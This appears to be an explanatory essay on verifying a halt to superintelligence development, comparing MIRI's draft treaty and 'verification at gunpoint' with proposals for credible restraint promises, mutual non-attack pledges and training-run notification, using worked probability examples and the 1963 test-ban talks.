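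Leaving the treaty would not protect a state that no longer trusted it. The state would have to give twelve months' notice, hand over or disable its chip clusters during that time, and accept that other members might still attack if they had evidence of forbidden work.

The proposal also describes stronger arrangements that it leaves out. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either government permanently shut down the other's chips. The target could then punish a broken promise without starting a war. But a coercer that was behind in AI would have fewer chips to lose, so the switches would restrain it less.

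The drafters want a treaty because they believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, whoever builds it. A government that shared this belief would not want to overtake the target during the halt, so its promise not to exploit the halt would be easier to believe than the same promise from a coercer that feared only losing the race. It would also be less willing to tolerate doubt about the target's compliance.

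### Verification at gunpoint

A member of MIRI's governance team describes how governments that feared superintelligence might treat one another under a treaty to stop its development. If ordinary inspections left them unsure that a member had stopped, they would spend billions of dollars on better methods and insist on more intrusive ones. A member that still could not satisfy them would face the destruction of its means of building superintelligence. MIRI calls this "verification at gunpoint". The imagined leader who issues the ultimatum demands proof "to a level I find sufficient".

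This standard is much harsher than the treaty's, which requires an attacker to have credible evidence that a state is cheating. Under verification at gunpoint, the accused state has to prove that it isn't. Both standards would justify attacking a state caught with a secret data centre, but only verification at gunpoint would justify attacking one where inspectors have found nothing and remain unsure.

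The threat could improve the coercer's evidence. In the earlier example, the coercer began with a 30% suspicion that the target had a hidden project and would attack unless a search lowered that to 10%. Suppose the threat frightened the target into opening its military bases and its companies' records, and inspectors could then find 80% of hidden projects instead of half. A clean search would then satisfy the coercer, and an honest target would be safer for having given way.

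A threat cannot improve the evidence beyond what inspectors can detect. Suppose that even with full access they would miss 40% of hidden projects, perhaps because some needed only a copied model and a few servers. If 30 of 100 targets were cheating, inspectors would catch 18. The other 12 would have clean results, as would all 70 honest targets, so a target with a clean result would still have about a 15% chance of cheating. A coercer that attacked every target with a clean result would hit nearly six honest states for every cheat.

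Under the treaty's standard, the coercer would have to leave all 82 alone and accept the 15% risk. Verification under threat of force shifts the burden of that doubt to the honest states. A government that foresaw this would have no reason to open its bases.

Greater fear makes the threat more believable but the coercer harder to satisfy. A government that thought a surviving project was a hundred times as bad as an attack, instead of ten times, would accept only a 1% chance that a project survived, instead of 10%, and would need inspectors who could find about 98% of hidden projects. MIRI's author expects some chips to escape any search, so a leader who wanted certainty would never be satisfied.

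The same essay suggests that an international authority could run a closely supervised "shadow" project with about as many chips as a cheat might have, to find out how far the cheat could get. This would help governments judge how much the missing chips mattered. The MIRI essay expresses mixed feelings about the idea, because the authority might create the danger it was trying to measure. The project would also be hard to organise under an ultimatum, since neither state would want the other to learn from the experiments.

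The draft treaty cites the American and British strikes on Iraq in 1998 and the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 as precedents for using force. Both show that states will attack over weapons programmes, but inspectors lost access after each. Iraq accepted its last inspections, in 2002–03, under threat of force, and the United States and its allies invaded despite them.

### How likely an attack is

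Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios in which the race to AGI might lead to preventive war. They conclude that the probability is low in absolute terms, whereas much of this literature assumes that a frightened state would attack. They also find that a state would be more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

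If they are right, a coercer that was behind would struggle to make its threat believed. In the bargaining example, if the chance of punishment for defiance falls from 0.3 to 0.1, complying saves the target at most 10, half of what its programme is worth. Even a perfect promise of restraint would then not persuade it to comply. Hendrycks and colleagues consider attacks much more likely. No state has yet been in this position, so the disagreement rests on judgements about how leaders would behave.

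The finding about monopolies is worrying for a target that stops while the coercer continues. A coercer that reached AGI during the halt might attack the target's remaining chips and laboratories to keep its new monopoly. Its promise to the target could therefore become less reliable every year, even if it was sincere when the target complied.

### Promises from the state in the lead

The leading state could try to remove the reason for the ultimatum by promising not to threaten its rivals' survival after it gets AGI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States might make such a promise believable. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss the idea, saying Russia would take no comfort from American assurances about superintelligence. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja don't consider whether a state could deliberately build trust in its assurances.

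Patell and Guest see two main difficulties. AGI might give the leader so much power that a penalty that looks enormous today would no longer matter to it. The leader's intentions might also change because new people take office or because dominance comes within reach.

Their model shows why a costly gesture isn't enough. Let D be what an aggressive leader would gain from dominating its rivals, and m the cost attached to its promise of restraint. If the leader incurs m only when it breaks the promise, dominating is worth D − m and restraint is worth 0, so it keeps the promise when m is at least as large as D. If it has already incurred m, dominating is worth D − m and restraint is worth −m, so dominating is better by D however large m is. An aggressive leader would willingly make the gesture, wait for AGI and then attack.

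They consider several ways of making betrayal expensive or impossible:

| Measure | How it would restrain the leader | Weakness once the leader has AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises, with more power for Congress over the use of force | Breaking them would damage the government's reputation | Other states might no longer be able to punish it, and voters might not want to |
| Chips in escrow | Another country would house them, let the leader use them remotely, and seize or destroy them after a betrayal | Dominance might be worth more than the chips, or the leader might recover them by force |
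| AI systems that refuse to help | Developers would train them to respect other states' sovereignty | Developers cannot make refusals reliable, and rivals could not rule out other systems |
| Weapons that work only in defence | Built-in controls would block a first strike | The leader could deceive the controls or build other weapons |
| Automatic penalties | A first strike would lock or destroy some of the leader's own assets | The leader could build replacements without the trigger |

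Escrow is the most practical of the stronger measures, because it uses ordinary chips and data centres. It could also help verify a halt, since inspectors could watch the chips in the host country. But the leader would have to put much of its computing power where it had little control over it. With refusals built into AI systems, as with a halt, rivals would need proof that no secret system existed.

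Patell and Guest are more hopeful about governments that are unsure whether they will be dominated. A rival might doubt that AGI makes dominance possible, that the United States will get there, or that it would use the opportunity. Suppose the rival gives each of these a 50% chance, conditional on the ones before it. It then sees a 12.5% chance of being dominated. If it would attack whenever that risk exceeded 10%, a promise that halved only its estimate of hostile intent would lower the risk to about 6% and prevent the attack. The promise also need not last forever, since the rival might catch up.

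A weak promise could therefore be enough before anyone has AGI. Afterwards, a promise would have to rest on something that the leader's new power could not overcome, and most of the measures in the table might not meet that condition. The coercer would have the same difficulty if it reached AGI while the target was observing a halt.

### Mutual restraint and resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for this to be enough, and also recommends better intelligence, keeping the United States from falling decisively behind, and above all building defences that would make an attack unrewarding.

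The promise would be believable mainly because breaking it would achieve little. Both states could still retaliate, and neither could destroy the other's AI industry in a single attack. This argument depends on Mazarr's view that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, through many small advances, none of which gives either state overwhelming power. If one did, the defences might fail just when the leading state had most reason to break its promise. Mazarr acknowledges that leaders could also behave dangerously if they wrongly believed such an advance was coming.

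Some of the defences would make a halt much harder to prove. Mazarr suggests hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, whereas MAIM depends on keeping it visible and vulnerable. A state that followed Mazarr's advice would be safer from attack, but if it later agreed to stop, it would have to persuade inspectors that it had revealed every site it had hidden.

### Warning instead of a halt

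A more modest agreement would let both states continue developing AI but require them to give notice of large training runs. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of a deal under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size before it starts and allow monitoring of it. Each state would give up much less than if it had to stop. An undetected run would also do less harm, because the other state would still be developing its own AI.

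Daley thinks such a deal is plausible only while both sides doubt that a small lead would last. A leader that expected a permanent advantage would not want to warn its rival. A coercer that feared its rival would gain such an advantage would find a warning inadequate, because its only way to stop AGI would still be the attack it had already threatened. The monitors would also have to be quick, because a developer could copy a finished model before anyone reported the run.

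Better monitoring can make agreement harder. Data on power use and chip failures may reveal how a laboratory works or how fast a country could mobilise its computers. The monitored state must also consider what more capable AI could later infer from the stored records. It therefore restricts access, its rival becomes less certain that it is complying, and opponents of the deal use that uncertainty to demand more access. Daley proposes that the inspected state be able to check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. Joint tests before the negotiations could establish what the equipment can detect and what sensitive information it exposes.

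Technical tests cannot determine how much doubt about a rival's compliance is acceptable. In the test-ban talks of 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three. If instruments had recorded 100 ambiguous tremors a year, seven inspections would have covered 7% of them and three would have covered 3%, but no seismologist could have shown that 7% was safe and 3% was not.

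The science left much open to dispute. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of the ban assumed this would be fairly easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work.

MIRI's limit of twenty challenge inspections a year and the 10% threshold in the bargaining example are also political choices. In 1963, governments could agree to a treaty that left out underground tests partly because such tests would not have destroyed either side's deterrent. A coercer that thinks one undetected AI project could destroy its own deterrent is much less able to accept a limit of three or seven inspections.
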